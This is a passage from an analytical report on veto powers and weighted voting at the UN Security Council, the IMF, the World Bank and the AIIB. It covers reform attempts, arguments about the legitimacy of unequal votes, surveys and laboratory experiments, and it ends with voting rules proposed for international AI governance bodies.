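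Uniting for Consensus wants more elected seats, some with longer or renewable terms, and no new permanent members. Its members include regional rivals of the main candidates. Italy has opposed a seat for Germany, Pakistan one for India, and Argentina and Mexico one for Brazil. Because of their resistance, the permanent members have not had to block anything. The failure of the talks is therefore poor evidence that Article 108 prevents enlargement, although governments may put less effort into a draft they expect a permanent member to reject.

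India holds that every permanent member of an enlarged Council must have a veto for as long as the veto exists. Harish said that permanent members without one would be "second class", and he also rejected a new category of members with longer terms. India was more flexible in an earlier joint proposal with Brazil, Germany and Japan, under which new permanent members would not have used a veto until a review fifteen years later. The African Union would prefer to abolish the veto, but wants it for two permanent African members if it remains. In 2024 the United States supported two permanent African seats without a veto.

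Some states want no vetoes at all. In General Assembly debates that Security Council Report summarises, New Zealand called the veto "undemocratic and anachronistic" and Argentina objected that it undermines the equality of states.

India's demand that new permanent members receive the veto is fair to them but would make the Council much more likely to deadlock. Suppose a council of 25 had eleven permanent members and needed 15 votes for a decision, the same 60% as today. If only the present five had vetoes, about 1.8% of all possible coalitions could pass a resolution. If all eleven had them, fewer than 0.05% could. Real members do not vote at random, but six more governments could still each block a decision alone. A veto would also let India protect its own interests, for example in Kashmir, in a way that a permanent seat without one would not.

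### Restraint without amendment

Because all five permanent members must ratify any Charter amendment, governments that dislike the veto have mostly tried to make it less useful or more embarrassing to cast. The oldest method is Uniting for Peace, which the General Assembly adopted on 3 November 1950, after the Soviet delegate had returned to the Council and resumed vetoing action on Korea. If a veto prevents the Council from acting, either body can call an emergency session of the Assembly. The Council needs nine votes to do so, and no member can veto the request because it is procedural.

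By Security Council Report's count, the Council has referred a deadlock to the Assembly eight times, most recently over Ukraine in February 2022, and the Assembly has invoked the procedure itself five times. The procedure's greatest success was probably in 1956. Israel attacked Egypt, and Britain and France vetoed calls for it to withdraw, then joined the attack. The Assembly responded by creating the first large UN peacekeeping force, which replaced the invading troops. But Egypt agreed to admit the force, and American financial pressure did much to make Britain withdraw.

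The Assembly can only recommend action. It has used the procedure only once to recommend support for a military operation, in Korea in February 1951, and scholars disagree about whether that resolution added anything to what the Council had already approved. During the war in Ukraine, it recommended an international register of damage, which the Council of Europe set up six months later, but it could not impose sanctions on Russia or order it to withdraw. The procedure has also become less necessary because the Assembly now meets throughout the year and often takes up matters that the Council is still considering, although the Charter restricts this. In 2016, for example, it created a body to collect evidence of crimes in Syria without calling an emergency session.

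### Debates after each veto

Since April 2022 the General Assembly has had to hold a debate within ten working days of every veto, unless an emergency session is already dealing with the matter. Liechtenstein led the campaign for this rule. In 2012 it and four other small states had proposed a resolution asking the permanent members to explain their vetoes and not to use them to block action against atrocities. They withdrew it after the permanent members opposed it and the UN's chief lawyer advised that it needed a two-thirds majority. The 2022 resolution asked for much less and passed by consensus, with Britain, France and the United States among its 83 sponsors.

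Security Council Report suggests why the United States, Britain and France supported the 2022 General Assembly resolution calling for a debate after a veto. Russia had just vetoed a draft resolution on its invasion of Ukraine. Britain and France had not cast a veto since 1989. Most American vetoes concerned Israel, which the Assembly already debated in an emergency session that it could reopen at any time.

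The Assembly held 13 such debates between June 2022 and the end of 2025. States do not have to explain their vetoes there, but every permanent member that cast a veto chose to speak. Denmark thought that pressure from the elected members may have helped save the Syria aid scheme in July 2022, after a Russian veto, but Russia vetoed the scheme again a year later.

Harish pointed to the number of vetoes since 2022 as proof that the rule has failed. The count is weak evidence either way, because the wars in Ukraine and Gaza would have led to more vetoes under any rule, and nobody can count the vetoes that embarrassment prevented. Still, having to face a debate did not deter Russia, China or the United States from blocking drafts they strongly opposed.

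### The pledge on mass atrocities

In 2015, France and Mexico launched a declaration supporting a voluntary agreement among the five permanent members not to use the veto in cases of mass atrocity. The idea dates from French planning papers of 1999, after NATO had bombed Yugoslavia over Kosovo without the Council's authorisation. In 2005, world leaders accepted a general responsibility to protect people from genocide and similar crimes, but they left out any commitment to restrain the veto, reportedly under pressure from China, Russia and the United States.

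AFPBB News' *安保理常任理事国の拒否権制限する決議案、英国も賛同* (2026) reported that support for the declaration grew from 107 states in March 2026 to 128 in September, when Britain joined. That is one short of two-thirds of the UN's members. Reaching two-thirds would not make the pledge binding, but diplomats hope it would make using a veto more politically damaging.

Britain gave up little by joining the initiative, because it had already accepted a similar commitment in a code of conduct that another group of states launched in 2015 and 130 UN members now support. Under the code, any state on the Council promises not to vote against a "credible" draft to stop or prevent atrocities. Britain had insisted on the word "credible", which lets each government judge whether the promise applies to a draft. China, Russia and the United States have cast every veto since 1989, and none of them has joined either initiative.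 So far, the only permanent members to make these pledges are Britain and France, which had already stopped using their vetoes.

### Obligatory abstention

Members have largely stopped observing obligatory abstention, the rule that Roosevelt and Churchill's governments spent months persuading Stalin to accept. The Council's official records show that members complied eight times between 1946 and 1951 (India four times, Britain three times and Egypt once). The legal scholar Enrico Milano, cited by Security Council Report, counted 16 failures to comply between 1952 and 1990. The last member to abstain expressly because of the rule was Argentina in June 1960, when the Council considered Israel's abduction of Adolf Eichmann from Argentine territory.

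When Russia vetoed a draft resolution on its planned referendum in Crimea in March 2014, no Council member said in explaining its vote that Russia should have abstained. The other permanent members may have feared losing their own votes in future disputes. Norway raised the point after Russia's veto of February 2022, and the UN's members called for compliance with the abstention rule in the Pact for the Future, a declaration of September 2024. Five months later, Russia vetoed two European amendments to an American draft on Ukraine.

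Enforcing the rule that parties to a dispute must abstain would be difficult even with more support. Members can argue that a conflict is a "situation" and not a "dispute", or that a draft belongs under Chapter VII, where the rule does not apply. Drafters could prevent the second argument by citing Chapter VI in the text. The General Assembly could also ask the International Court of Justice for an advisory opinion on what counts as a dispute, which it has not done, but an opinion would not by itself stop the Council's president from counting a vote. In practice, Stalin's successors have recovered much of what he conceded at Yalta, and the other permanent members have kept the same freedom, without any amendment to the Charter.

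### Votes at the IMF and the World Bank

The distribution of votes at the financial institutions has changed much more, though often to the disadvantage of small states. Each IMF member had 250 basic votes for more than sixty years, so the total number of basic votes grew only with membership, which roughly quadrupled, while votes from quotas grew about 24-fold. *Governance in Bretton Woods Institutions* (Beltran 2005), a paper for the G24 group of developing countries, found that basic votes had fallen from 11.3% of the IMF total to 2.11%. At the World Bank they had fallen from 10.87% to 2.8%. Restoring the original share at the IMF would have required about 1,480 basic votes for each of its 184 members.

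Reforms agreed in 2008 tripled basic votes at the IMF and doubled them at the World Bank. They also fixed basic votes as a percentage of the total, so that later quota increases could not erode them. Basic votes, which mainly benefit small states, make up about 5.5% of the total at each institution, half their share in the 1940s. On Beltran's figures, the reform alone would have reduced the American share at the IMF only slightly, from 17.1% to about 16.5%, still above the 15% needed for a veto.

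Members have raised quotas many times, but Beltran found no case in which the Fund had cut a quota because the formula gave a lower figure. A country's share therefore falls only when other quotas grow faster than its own. High-income countries' share of the votes has fallen from more than three-quarters to about two-thirds, according to Nordquist and Christoph's *Governance Reform of the Bretton Woods Institutions* (2024), a paper for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank.

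The American veto in the IMF survived the decline in the American voting share because members raised the majorities needed for important decisions. In 1969 they set an 85% threshold for general changes in quotas and for the new SDRs. The six members of the European Economic Community had pressed for this threshold because it gave them a veto if they voted together. In 1978, with the American share down to about a fifth, members raised the threshold for amending the Articles from 80% to 85%. The World Bank did the same in 1989.

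### The 2010 reform

In December 2010 the IMF's governors voted to double total quotas and move more than 6% of quota shares to fast-growing and under-represented economies. The reform raised China's share from 4.0% to 6.4%, making it the third-largest member by quota. More than 95% of the votes were in favour, according to a World Economic Forum article. The United States had helped to negotiate the reform, but Congress did not approve it until December 2015. The quota increase, due by October 2012, was therefore delayed until January 2016.

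*Shareholding Formulas in International Financial Institutions* (Gu and Liu, 2022) cites the view that the United States feared the reform would be a "down payment" on larger transfers that would eventually threaten its veto. The reform itself did not threaten the veto, since it left the American share of votes almost unchanged. Some members of Congress also objected to the cost or to the Fund's lending in Europe.

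The World Economic Forum published a proposal to bypass Congress by separating the quota increase from the rest of the package, so that willing members could pay in at once. If every other member had doubled its quota while the United States waited, the American share of quotas would have fallen from about 17.7% to just under 10%, and the United States would have lost its veto until Congress acted. But the separation also required 85% of the votes, so it could not pass without American support.

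Congress kept control over both authorisation and funding. It authorised the American governor at the IMF to accept an increase of SDR 40.87 billion, but only to the extent that it had appropriated the money in advance, according to PolicyRisk's *Quota Increase*. An administration that negotiates a reform at the IMF therefore also needs Congress's approval, and foreign governments have to satisfy a legislature that takes no part in the negotiations.

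### The latest reviews

The IMF quota review that ended in 2020 changed no quotas. The next one, in December 2023, approved a 50% increase in every member's quota, which left shares unchanged and so avoided the argument over them. The Bretton Woods Committee's *Understanding IMF Quota Reform* explains that the American administration asked Congress to approve the increase on the basis that the United States would keep its veto and no other country would gain relative power.

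Even this increase has stalled. It needs the consent of members holding 85% of quotas, and in October 2025 the consents were 12.22 percentage points short, by the IMF's count. The United States, which had not consented, holds 17.46% of quotas according to the Congressional Research Service. Its consent alone would be enough, and without it the other members together could reach only 82.54%. The Fund later moved the deadline to 15 November 2026 (IMF, *Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas*, 2026). Its managing director, Kristalina Georgieva, had said in April that she was optimistic about winning approval from Congress that year (Lawder and Shalal, Reuters).

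In April 2026, the ministers who guide the Fund endorsed the Diriyah Guiding Principles, which are meant to shape the next attempt to redistribute quotas. IMF (2026) called them a milestone. Bretton Woods Project's *IMFC Chair's summary analysis Spring Meetings 2026* (2026) noted that the United States, the largest shareholder, had still not ratified the previous review. Also that month, Pete Sessions, a Republican congressman, introduced a bill that would require the United States to oppose a quota increase for any of the ten largest members that failed tests of its currency policy, unless the president waived the rule, according to Congress.wiki's *Exchange Rate Accountability Act of 2026* (2026).

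The World Bank based its members' shares on IMF quotas for most of its history, but adopted its own formula in 2010 and revised it in 2016. In April 2018 its members approved a $13 billion capital increase that raised China's share of the capital from about 4.7% to about 6%. In return, China and other middle-income borrowers accepted more expensive loans. The Bank's president admitted they were not happy about this, AFP reported in *World Bank shareholders approve $13 bln capital increase* (2018). Another review in 2020 achieved little. Each member has the right to buy enough new shares to keep its percentage, and Gu and Liu explain that over-represented members refuse to give up this right. The Bank scheduled another review for 2025, and in April 2026 the American share was still about 16%.

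### Votes and output

The table compares IMF votes with rounded shares of world output in 2025, based on the Fund's estimates. Purchasing power parity adjusts for lower prices in poorer countries. The last column combines output at market exchange rates (60%) and at purchasing power parity (40%), as the quota formula does.

| Member | Share of IMF votes | Output at market exchange rates | Output at purchasing power parity | Combined output |
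|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 16.5% | 26% | 15% | 22% |
| China | 6.1% | 17% | 20% | 18% |
| India | 2.6% | 3.5% | 8.5% | 5.5% |

China has about a third of the votes it would have if they were allocated by output, India about half and the United States about three-quarters. The main over-represented members are other countries, particularly in Europe, where Brookings found that actual quotas were higher than the formula's results. If votes were based on output alone, the United States would keep its veto over decisions that need 85% of the votes, and China would gain one.

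Partial corrections are more dangerous to the American position. If China's quota alone rose enough to double its share, roughly what the formula implied in 2019, total quotas would grow by about 7% and the American share of votes would fall to about 15.4%. If India's share doubled as well, the American share would fall to about 14.8%, and the United States would lose its veto unless Congress funded an increase in the American quota.

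Nordquist and Christoph expect congressional opposition to keep China's share from passing 15%, because Congress will not give up the American veto. A Chinese share above 15% would not in itself remove that veto, but it would give China a veto too, which Congress might dislike just as much.

### Why the weights moved and the vetoes did not

At both the UN and the IMF, the holder of a privilege can block any amendment that would reduce it. The holder has little reason to agree unless it gets something in return or refusing would seriously harm its interests.

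The financial institutions' need for money regularly creates opportunities to renegotiate voting shares. When the world economy grows, the International Monetary Fund needs larger quotas to keep its lending in proportion, and rising economies can offer to supply more of the total. The United States can accept a smaller share of the votes in exchange for providing a smaller share of the funding. It has also been able to reduce its share gradually without losing its veto.

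The Security Council has no comparable bargain. The UN revises members' contributions to its budget every three years, but the contributions do not affect votes in the Council. Japan paid about a fifth of the regular budget in 2000 without having a permanent seat. China's share has risen from about 1% then to 20% now, while its formal power has stayed the same. The Council also does not need new capital for which rising states could ask for a veto in return.

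A veto can be reduced by degrees, as a share of votes can, and several governments proposed narrowing the UN veto in 1945. The permanent members have had no sufficient reason to agree. The American veto at the IMF has lasted as long as the vetoes at the UN. Members changed the voting weights while preserving it, and in 1978 they changed the voting threshold in order to preserve it.

Nordquist and Christoph recommend replacing negotiated reviews with gradual, automatic adjustments under fixed rules. Congress would no longer have to approve each adjustment, but adopting the system would be harder than they suggest, because every member can veto a change to the rule that protects its own quota. A state that expects to decline would have to give up its protection in advance. It might do so when an institution is new and nobody knows who will decline, as the United States did when it accepted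 that its majority at Intelsat would be temporary.

### The Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank

The slow pace of reform may have been one reason China founded the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank (AIIB), in which it had the largest share. China proposed the bank in October 2013, while the US Congress was still holding up the 2010 IMF reform, and the bank opened in January 2016, the same month that the reform took effect. The timing suggests a connection but does not prove one. China also wanted to finance infrastructure abroad and win influence in Asia, and it might have founded the bank even with more votes in the IMF and the World Bank. It stayed in both institutions, but the AIIB gave it another place to lend and so a better alternative to them.

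The AIIB's voting rules resemble those of the older institutions. Gu and Liu, two Chinese law professors, report that shares depend only on output, with 75% of the capital reserved for members in Asia and Oceania, including Russia. China holds about 31% of the capital, more than the next five shareholders combined. Basic votes make up 12% of the total, more than twice the IMF's share, and each of the 57 founding members could receive another 600 votes. These votes reduce China's voting share to just over 26%.

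The most important decisions, including electing the president, increasing the capital and amending the treaty, need the support of two-thirds of the governors, together holding 75% of the votes. China can therefore block them alone, much as the United States can at the IMF, but its share of the votes is little more than a percentage point above the minimum needed to do so. During the negotiations, Chinese officials said that they were not seeking a veto and that China's share would fall as others joined. China had at first offered to supply up to half the capital, which might have given it a more dominant position than the final terms did.

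Gu and Liu defend the veto as a reward for the state that took the lead and bore the cost of founding the bank. They consider a veto based on a percentage the "lesser of two evils" compared with one that names its holders. Britain, France and Germany accepted these terms and joined, despite American disapproval. But a member can dilute China's share only by buying existing shares or persuading the bank to create more. The treaty set aside 16,150 of the bank's million shares for new members from the region. If Japan joined and wanted a stake that matched its economy, the bank would probably have to increase its capital, which China could veto.

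## Statements, surveys and experiments on legitimacy

Gu and Liu defend China's veto in the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank on moral grounds, as a reward for founding the bank. Defenders of unequal votes at the UN and the IMF have made similar claims, and their critics have usually appealed to the equality of states.

### Equal states and unequal burdens

The case for equal votes starts from the fact that an institution's decisions bind all its members, however unequal their power. No member should therefore be able to enforce a rule on the others and exempt itself. The Security Council veto clearly violates this principle, because a permanent member can vote for sanctions on other states and block them against itself. Weighted votes violate it less openly, but a government with 0.05% of the votes has almost no say in decisions that may determine its budget.

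Defenders reply that equality among states is different from equality among people. If each government has one vote, a citizen of a small island state counts for thousands of times as much as a citizen of India. This is a good objection to one vote per state, but it supports votes based on population, which would not give Britain a veto or the Netherlands its share of IMF votes. In *Reforming the IMF's Weighted Voting System*, Rapkin and Strand discuss a proposal by Vijay Kelkar, a former executive director of the Fund, to give more weight to both population and the equality of states.

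A stronger defence of unequal votes is that some states bear more of the burden. With equal votes, a majority that contributes little could commit the money and soldiers of a minority that contributes a lot. The main contributors' parliaments would justifiably object.

However, money is only one kind of burden. A government that borrows from the IMF may have to cut spending and raise taxes, and its citizens suffer if the programme fails. Bangladesh, India, Nepal and Rwanda have also long supplied many more UN peacekeepers than any permanent member. The argument is also better at justifying a state's control over its own contribution than its control over what others do. It can support an American say in how the Fund lends American dollars, but not the Soviet veto that kept Ireland out of the UN in 1946.

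The last defence is that an unequal institution may be better than none. If strong states would stay out of one with equal votes, insisting on equality could hurt the weak states it is meant to protect. The economist Lawrence Officer, whom Rapkin and Strand cite, makes a version of this argument for the IMF. Allocating votes according to existing power gives large economies a reason to work through the Fund rather than bypass it.

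The philosopher G. A. Cohen described a weakness in arguments of this form. A kidnapper can truthfully tell parents that paying the ransom is best for their child, but cannot use this to justify taking the money, because the kidnapper created the need to pay. Similarly, small states may have been right to accept the veto in 1945, but a great power's threat to stay out would not show that it was entitled to one. Even if sound, the argument justifies only the smallest privilege that would bring the strong state in, and only for as long as that state needs it. It would not justify the French veto if France would have joined without one.

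Rapkin and Strand recommend a double majority as a compromise between the two principles. A decision would need the support of most members and most of the weighted votes. At today's IMF, rich countries with 60% of the votes would still need a coalition of at least 96 of the 191 members, and 96 small members would still need enough partners to bring their combined share above half the votes. This would be fairer to both groups, but each could block the other, so the Fund would find it harder to act.

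### The debate of 1946

The General Assembly first debated the use of the veto at length in late 1946. Australia proposed asking the permanent members to use it with more restraint, and Cuba wanted to revise the Charter. Most speakers agreed with Australia that the permanent members had abused their privilege, but only a few supported Cuba.

New Zealand's delegate called it absurd that a permanent member's absence or abstention might count as a veto, and saw no reason for a veto over any stage of peaceful settlement. The delegate said New Zealand had accepted the Charter under pressure and would abide by it, but would vote for any proposal to amend the veto, even one with no chance of passing. Several Spanish-speaking American delegations, by contrast, resented the accusation that they had abstained on Article 27 at San Francisco because of pressure.

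The disagreement matters because consent is one of the main grounds for calling an unequal rule legitimate. A state that agreed freely has less reason to complain than one that gave in. But a government's statement that it agreed freely, or that it was forced, is not reliable evidence of which happened. A government that yielded would not want to admit it, and one that wanted the rule changed had reason to say it was forced. In any case, they all faced the same choice in 1945 between a Charter with the veto and probably no Charter.

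Tom Connally, again representing the United States, defended the veto by arguing that great-power unanimity was essential, because a Council decision against the determined opposition of a permanent member would mean war. But he accepted that the permanent members had a special duty to reach agreement, should use the veto only in rare and exceptional cases, and had the same obligations as every other member. He did not claim that the United States had earned its privilege. His argument is fairly convincing for sanctions and force, but it does not justify the vetoes that the Soviet Union was already casting against new members, since admitting Portugal, for example, was very unlikely to start a war.

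The Assembly adopted a resolution asking the permanent members to make sure their voting privilege did not stop the Council from deciding promptly. The resolution had no visible effect on the Soviet Union, which continued to use its veto.

### Counting praise and criticism

*The Legitimacy of the UN Security Council* (Binder and Heupel 2015) examines the General Assembly's debates on the Council's annual report in every third year from 1991 to 2009. On average, 43 states spoke in each of the seven debates, and 117 spoke at least once. Binder and Heupel classified 1,531 statements by topic and as praise or criticism. To avoid giving extra weight to long speeches, they counted each speaker at most once for praise and once for criticism per topic in each debate.

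Some 73% of the statements were negative. Of these, 65% concerned the Council's procedures, 24% its performance and 11% whether it had exceeded its legal powers. Great-power dominance, which includes the veto, made up only 10% of the criticism. But the balance of praise and criticism varied greatly between topics:

| Topic | Critical statements | Approving statements | Share critical |
|---|---|---|---|
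| Transparency | 229 | 159 | 59% |
| Participation in formal decisions | 212 | 14 | 94% |
| Success in carrying out its mandate | 209 | 129 | 62% |
| Accountability | 175 | 73 | 71% |
| Great-power dominance | 115 | 6 | 95% |

The 10% figure therefore understates how controversial the veto was. Each speaker counted only once per topic, so about 115 of roughly 300 speeches, or 38%, criticised great-power dominance, and only six defended it. Governments complained about secrecy more often, perhaps because they could hope to change it. The Council had begun to brief other states after closed meetings, and many speakers gave it credit for this.

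Binder and Heupel recognise that diplomats may not mean what they say. Non-democracies criticised the Council's procedures more than democracies did, probably more because they wanted influence than because they valued democracy. States serving on the Council complained less, and targets of its sanctions or military missions complained more. Debates on annual reports also tend to attract criticism, so the 73% is a poor measure of how many governments reject the Council's authority. But this would not easily explain why speakers almost never praised the great powers' position, because the same speakers praised other things.

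States have found it easier to criticise the permanent members than to agree on who should join them. Binder and Heupel's *Rising Powers, UN Security Council Reform, and the Failure of Rhetorical Coercion* examines the General Assembly's 2005 debate on reform, in which Brazil, Germany, India and Japan tried to shame others into supporting their claims to permanent seats. The four countries persuaded neither the permanent members nor the wider membership.

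At the IMF, resentment of the voting weights is hard to separate from other grievances. Rapkin and Strand list the American veto, Europe's hold on the post of managing director, the crowded groups of countries that share one director, and the staffing of the Fund, where people from English-speaking industrial countries held 47% of the department head posts. They also found that developing countries as a whole had more votes than the Fund's economic measures would have given them, although many East Asian countries had fewer. Much of the complaint must therefore be about the measures. A government that wants votes to reflect population or the equality of states will not be satisfied by a more accurate calculation of its share of output.

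### Approval as a sign of agreement

In a 2005 article on why the Security Council's approval can make a war seem legitimate, Voeten argues that a veto may add to the Council's authority even if most governments resent it. After the Gulf War of 1991, governments began to behave as if failing to get the Council's approval for a war would harm them, although its procedures had become no fairer. Voeten's explanation is that they wanted political reassurance that a war would not threaten them, rather than an impartial judgement of whether it was right.

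Voeten describes the Council as an "elite pact" that helps governments to "coordinate what limits to the exercise of power should be defended". If the United States uses force with the Council's approval, other states can assume that the main powers accept it, and cooperate. If it acts without approval, each government knows that others are likely to see a breach too, which makes joint resistance easier. If the Council could approve wars over Russia's or China's objection, its approval would not assure other states that the main powers accepted them.

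A related argument, which Binder and Heupel attribute to Alexander Thompson and Terrence Chapman, is that approval gives other governments information about an intervention's aims. Suppose these governments think a superpower's proposed intervention is equally likely to be limited or a bid for domination. If a council of the superpower's friends would approve 90% of limited interventions and 70% of bids for domination, its approval would raise the chance that the intervention was limited from 50% to only about 56% (0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.7)). If a rival with a veto would let through 60% of limited interventions and 5% of bids for domination, approval would raise the chance to 92%, but the rival would also block 40% of limited interventions.

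This reasoning supports a veto for states that are likely to oppose the superpower. Britain's approval of an American war is much less informative than Russia's or China's. The reasoning does not justify vetoes over humanitarian aid or membership, where outsiders have less need for reassurance.

Binder and Heupel object that governments do not seem to accept the Council's role as an elite pact. Only three of the 1,531 statements criticised the Council for failing to restrain the great powers, and none praised it for succeeding. However, a government can resent a pact and still heed what its members agree on, so behaviour is a better test than speeches. Other countries paid most of the cost of the 1991 war against Iraq, which the Council had authorised, while the United States paid for nearly all of the 2003 invasion, which the Council had not authorised. This fits Voeten's argument, but Iraq's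 invasion of Kuwait alone could explain much of the extra help in 1991.

### What citizens care about

In *Institutional sources of legitimacy for international organisations*, Dellmuth, Scholte and Tallberg (2019) tested whether people have more confidence in an international organisation when they hear that it gives everyone an equal say. They surveyed about 5,700 people in late 2016, roughly 1,400 to 1,600 each in Germany, the Philippines, South Africa and the United States. Most respondents read a one-sentence description of an organisation before rating their confidence in it from 0 to 10, while a control group gave a rating without reading a description. The descriptions were hypothetical and all favourable.

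| Quality in the description | Average rise in confidence |
|---|---|
| Promotes democracy within countries | 0.53 |
| Makes decisions efficiently | 0.46 |
| Makes decisions openly | 0.43 |
| Distributes benefits equally | 0.38 |
| Solves problems effectively | 0.37 |
| Gives an equal say in decisions | 0.26 |

All six effects were statistically significant when Dellmuth and colleagues pooled the answers, but an equal say had the smallest effect. It had no significant effect when they looked separately at the IMF, the UN's work on military conflict and the UN's work on climate change, although they had fewer answers for each and could have missed a small effect. Citizens of these four countries seem to care less about equal influence than diplomats in the General Assembly do.

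The experiment may understate how much a veto harms perceived legitimacy. People usually react more to bad news than to good news, and no participant read that five states can block any decision. Dellmuth and colleagues cite an earlier study by Tana Johnson, which found that organisations lose perceived legitimacy when they give states such as the United States and Russia a special say. Johnson did not assign voting rules at random, so other differences between the organisations may explain part of that result.

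Each description in the 2016 experiment mentioned only one quality, so the experiment could not show whether unfair procedure still matters when results are good. *Communication about Authority and Purpose* reports a later experiment that varied several features of an organisation at once. On average, procedure and performance both still affected people's judgements, but the average could hide a weaker effect of procedure among organisations that perform well. "Procedure" also covers more than voting rights, and the 2016 results suggest that people value openness and speed more than voting rights.

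In *Does international pooling of authority affect the perceived legitimacy of global governance?*, Anderson, Bernauer and Kachi (2018) asked 1,600 people in Germany and 1,600 in the United States about a fictional climate conference of 190 countries. Some read that the conference decided by consensus, which gives every country a veto, and others read that it decided by majority. The survey also varied whether national legislatures had to approve the result. Neither the voting rule nor the approval requirement had a significant effect on whether people thought the conference legitimate.

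Respondents understood that the strongest version would give their country less control. But Anderson, Bernauer and Kachi reported in a 2017 working paper on the same experiment that only the Americans thought majority voting in itself reduced their government's control. The experiment could also have missed a moderate effect, because the range of plausible differences between the weakest and strongest versions was 18 percentage points wide in each country.

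American officials in 1945 insisted that their public would not accept an organisation that could overrule the United States. These results give some reason to doubt that such demands always come from voters. However, a fictional climate conference is a mild test, because it could not send any country's army to war and no politician was campaigning against it.

That last difference matters because political leaders can change people's minds about institutions. *Elite Communication and the Popular Legitimacy of International Organizations* describes an experiment about five organisations with almost 10,000 people in three countries. Messages from national governments and civil-society groups had more influence than messages from the organisations themselves, whether the messages were about procedures or performance. A voting rule that few citizens notice could therefore quickly become unpopular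 if a government attacked it.

### Veto players in the laboratory

Laboratory experiments can compare otherwise similar committees with and without a veto, which historical cases do not allow. In a standard game, a three-person committee divides a sum of money by majority vote. A randomly chosen member proposes a division, and if the others reject it, the money shrinks and the committee tries again. *Essays on veto bargaining games* (Sung, 2007) used two versions of this game. The money shrank by 50% after each failure in the urgent version and by 5% in the less urgent one.

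Suppose that one of the three has a veto. If δ is the share of the money that remains after a failed proposal, and each member accepts any offer at least as good as waiting, the veto player's expected share is

(2 − δ) ÷ (6 − 5δ)

With δ at 0.5, this is 1.5 ÷ 3.5, or 43%, compared with 33% for each member when nobody has a veto. With δ at 0.95, when members lose little by waiting, it is 1.05 ÷ 1.25, or 84%. The share is larger because a proposer without a veto must then offer the veto player 80% of the money to win its consent, compared with 21% when δ is 0.5. On this reasoning, a veto is worth most to a state that loses little by waiting.

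In the experiment reported in *Veto power in committees* (Kagel, Sung and Winter, 2010), student committees with a veto player took longer to reach a decision than those without one, so they lost more of the money to delay, and their decisions had less support. In theory, these committees would have agreed at once and lost nothing. Having a veto greatly strengthened a member's position as proposer. Members without a veto were much more willing to compromise than the veto player.

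These results show that a veto can cause delay even among people with no history of conflict and no voters to please. They cannot show whether founders should grant a veto, because the money is available whether or not the veto player is satisfied, and nobody can leave to form another committee. Failure to agree also costs every student money, whereas a state that vetoes a resolution may prefer the status quo to any available compromise. A government also has advisers, allies and future votes to consider, which could make it more patient or more stubborn than a student.

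A different experiment suggests that the exact form of a veto matters. Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe (2016), in *Unanimous Rules in the Laboratory*, studied committees whose members each had some information about which decision was right. Majority rule with a veto worked better than unanimity. Under unanimity, any vote against a proposal blocks it, so members with mild doubts may hide them. Majority rule with a veto lets members vote no without blocking the proposal, so they can reveal what they know and save the veto for strong objections. The freedom of the Security Council's permanent members to abstain has a similar advantage.

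### When members stop cooperating

Loss of legitimacy should matter most when an institution depends on voluntary help. Binder and Heupel point out in later work that the Security Council cannot send peacekeepers or enforce sanctions by itself. It therefore relies on support from governments that have no veto and usually no seat.

African governments withheld that support in 1998. The Council had imposed sanctions on Libya for refusing to hand over two men suspected of bombing an airliner over Lockerbie, Scotland. The sanctions had no end date, so the United States and Britain could veto any attempt to lift them. In June, the Organization of African Unity announced that its members would stop observing the sanctions from September unless the two powers accepted a trial in a neutral country. In August, they agreed to a trial in the Netherlands. Libya handed over the men the following April,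 and the Council suspended the sanctions.

The threat worked partly because so many governments made it together, and they argued openly that two powers were misusing their position. But Libya had also spent years courting African leaders, often with money, and some of its neighbours were losing trade. It is difficult to say how many would have defied the Council over legitimacy alone. States break sanctions for profit and obey them out of fear or self-interest, so their behaviour does not directly show whether they consider the Council legitimate.

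Dissatisfied states with enough money can build alternatives. Japan proposed an Asian Monetary Fund in 1997, during the region's financial crisis, but dropped the idea after the United States and the IMF opposed it. Asian governments then agreed to lend each other currency in emergencies. Rapkin and Strand thought this arrangement might one day partly replace the IMF, but it has not. The governments later pooled their agreements into a $240 billion fund, but a member can draw most of its share only if it also has an IMF programme. Votes were not the only reason Asian governments wanted an alternative. They were also angry about the harsh conditions on IMF loans, and might have wanted one even with larger quotas.

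Studies of many organisations find that legitimacy crises do only modest damage. *On Legitimacy Crises and the Resources of Global Governance Institutions* (Bes, Sommerer and Agné, 2019) tracked the staff and finances of 21 institutions from 1985 to 2015 and called the effects of such crises "surprisingly weak". Criticism from elites led to deep cuts within a few years, while mass protests took longer to have an effect. *Global Legitimacy Crises* (Sommerer, Agné, Zelli and colleagues, 2022) looked at 32 organisations over three decades and found that a crisis can also benefit an institution.

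Neither study separates anger about voting privileges from other kinds of criticism. Budgets are also a poor measure of that anger, because the states with the fewest votes usually contribute the least. The IMF's resources would barely change if every low-income country lost faith in it. That loss of faith would still harm the Fund in other ways, since it relies on borrowers to provide accurate information and carry out agreed policies, as Rapkin and Strand note.

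A strong state that loses faith in an institution can do much more financial damage than a weak one. Bexell, Jönsson and Uhlin (2022), in *Legitimation and Delegitimation in Global Governance*, give the example of the United States, which in 2020 cut its funding to the World Health Organization (WHO) and announced that it was leaving. Each WHO member has one vote, so defenders of special rights could cite the episode as a warning against equal voting, but such rights have not kept the United States loyal elsewhere. Chesterman (2025) sees President Trump's "America First" rhetoric as part of a wider loss of faith in global institutions, and notes that the United States sits at the top of the order it is attacking. In 2025 Trump berated the other members in a speech to the UN General Assembly, although the United States still had its veto in the Security Council and the largest vote at the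 IMF.

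## Voting rules proposed for international AI institutions

No worldwide institution yet has power over how governments or companies develop AI. But since 2025 researchers have published several designs for one, some with voting rules detailed enough to work out who could pass or block a decision. The designers face much the same problem as the founders of international institutions in the 1940s, because two states have most of what an agreement would need to control. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) cites a UN scientific panel's estimate that the United States has about 75% of the computing power of the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15%.

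### A council of two

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, wants to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI much better than people at every mental task, until doing so is safe. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty by the institute's technical governance team. The treaty would ban training any AI with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, about a third of the number used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model. Training runs of between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval.

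An Executive Council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members. It could act only when both agreed. Either could also veto decisions of the Coalition Technical Body, the agency that would track AI chips and set technical limits. Any training run that needed approval, in any country, would have to satisfy both an American and a Chinese inspector on site.

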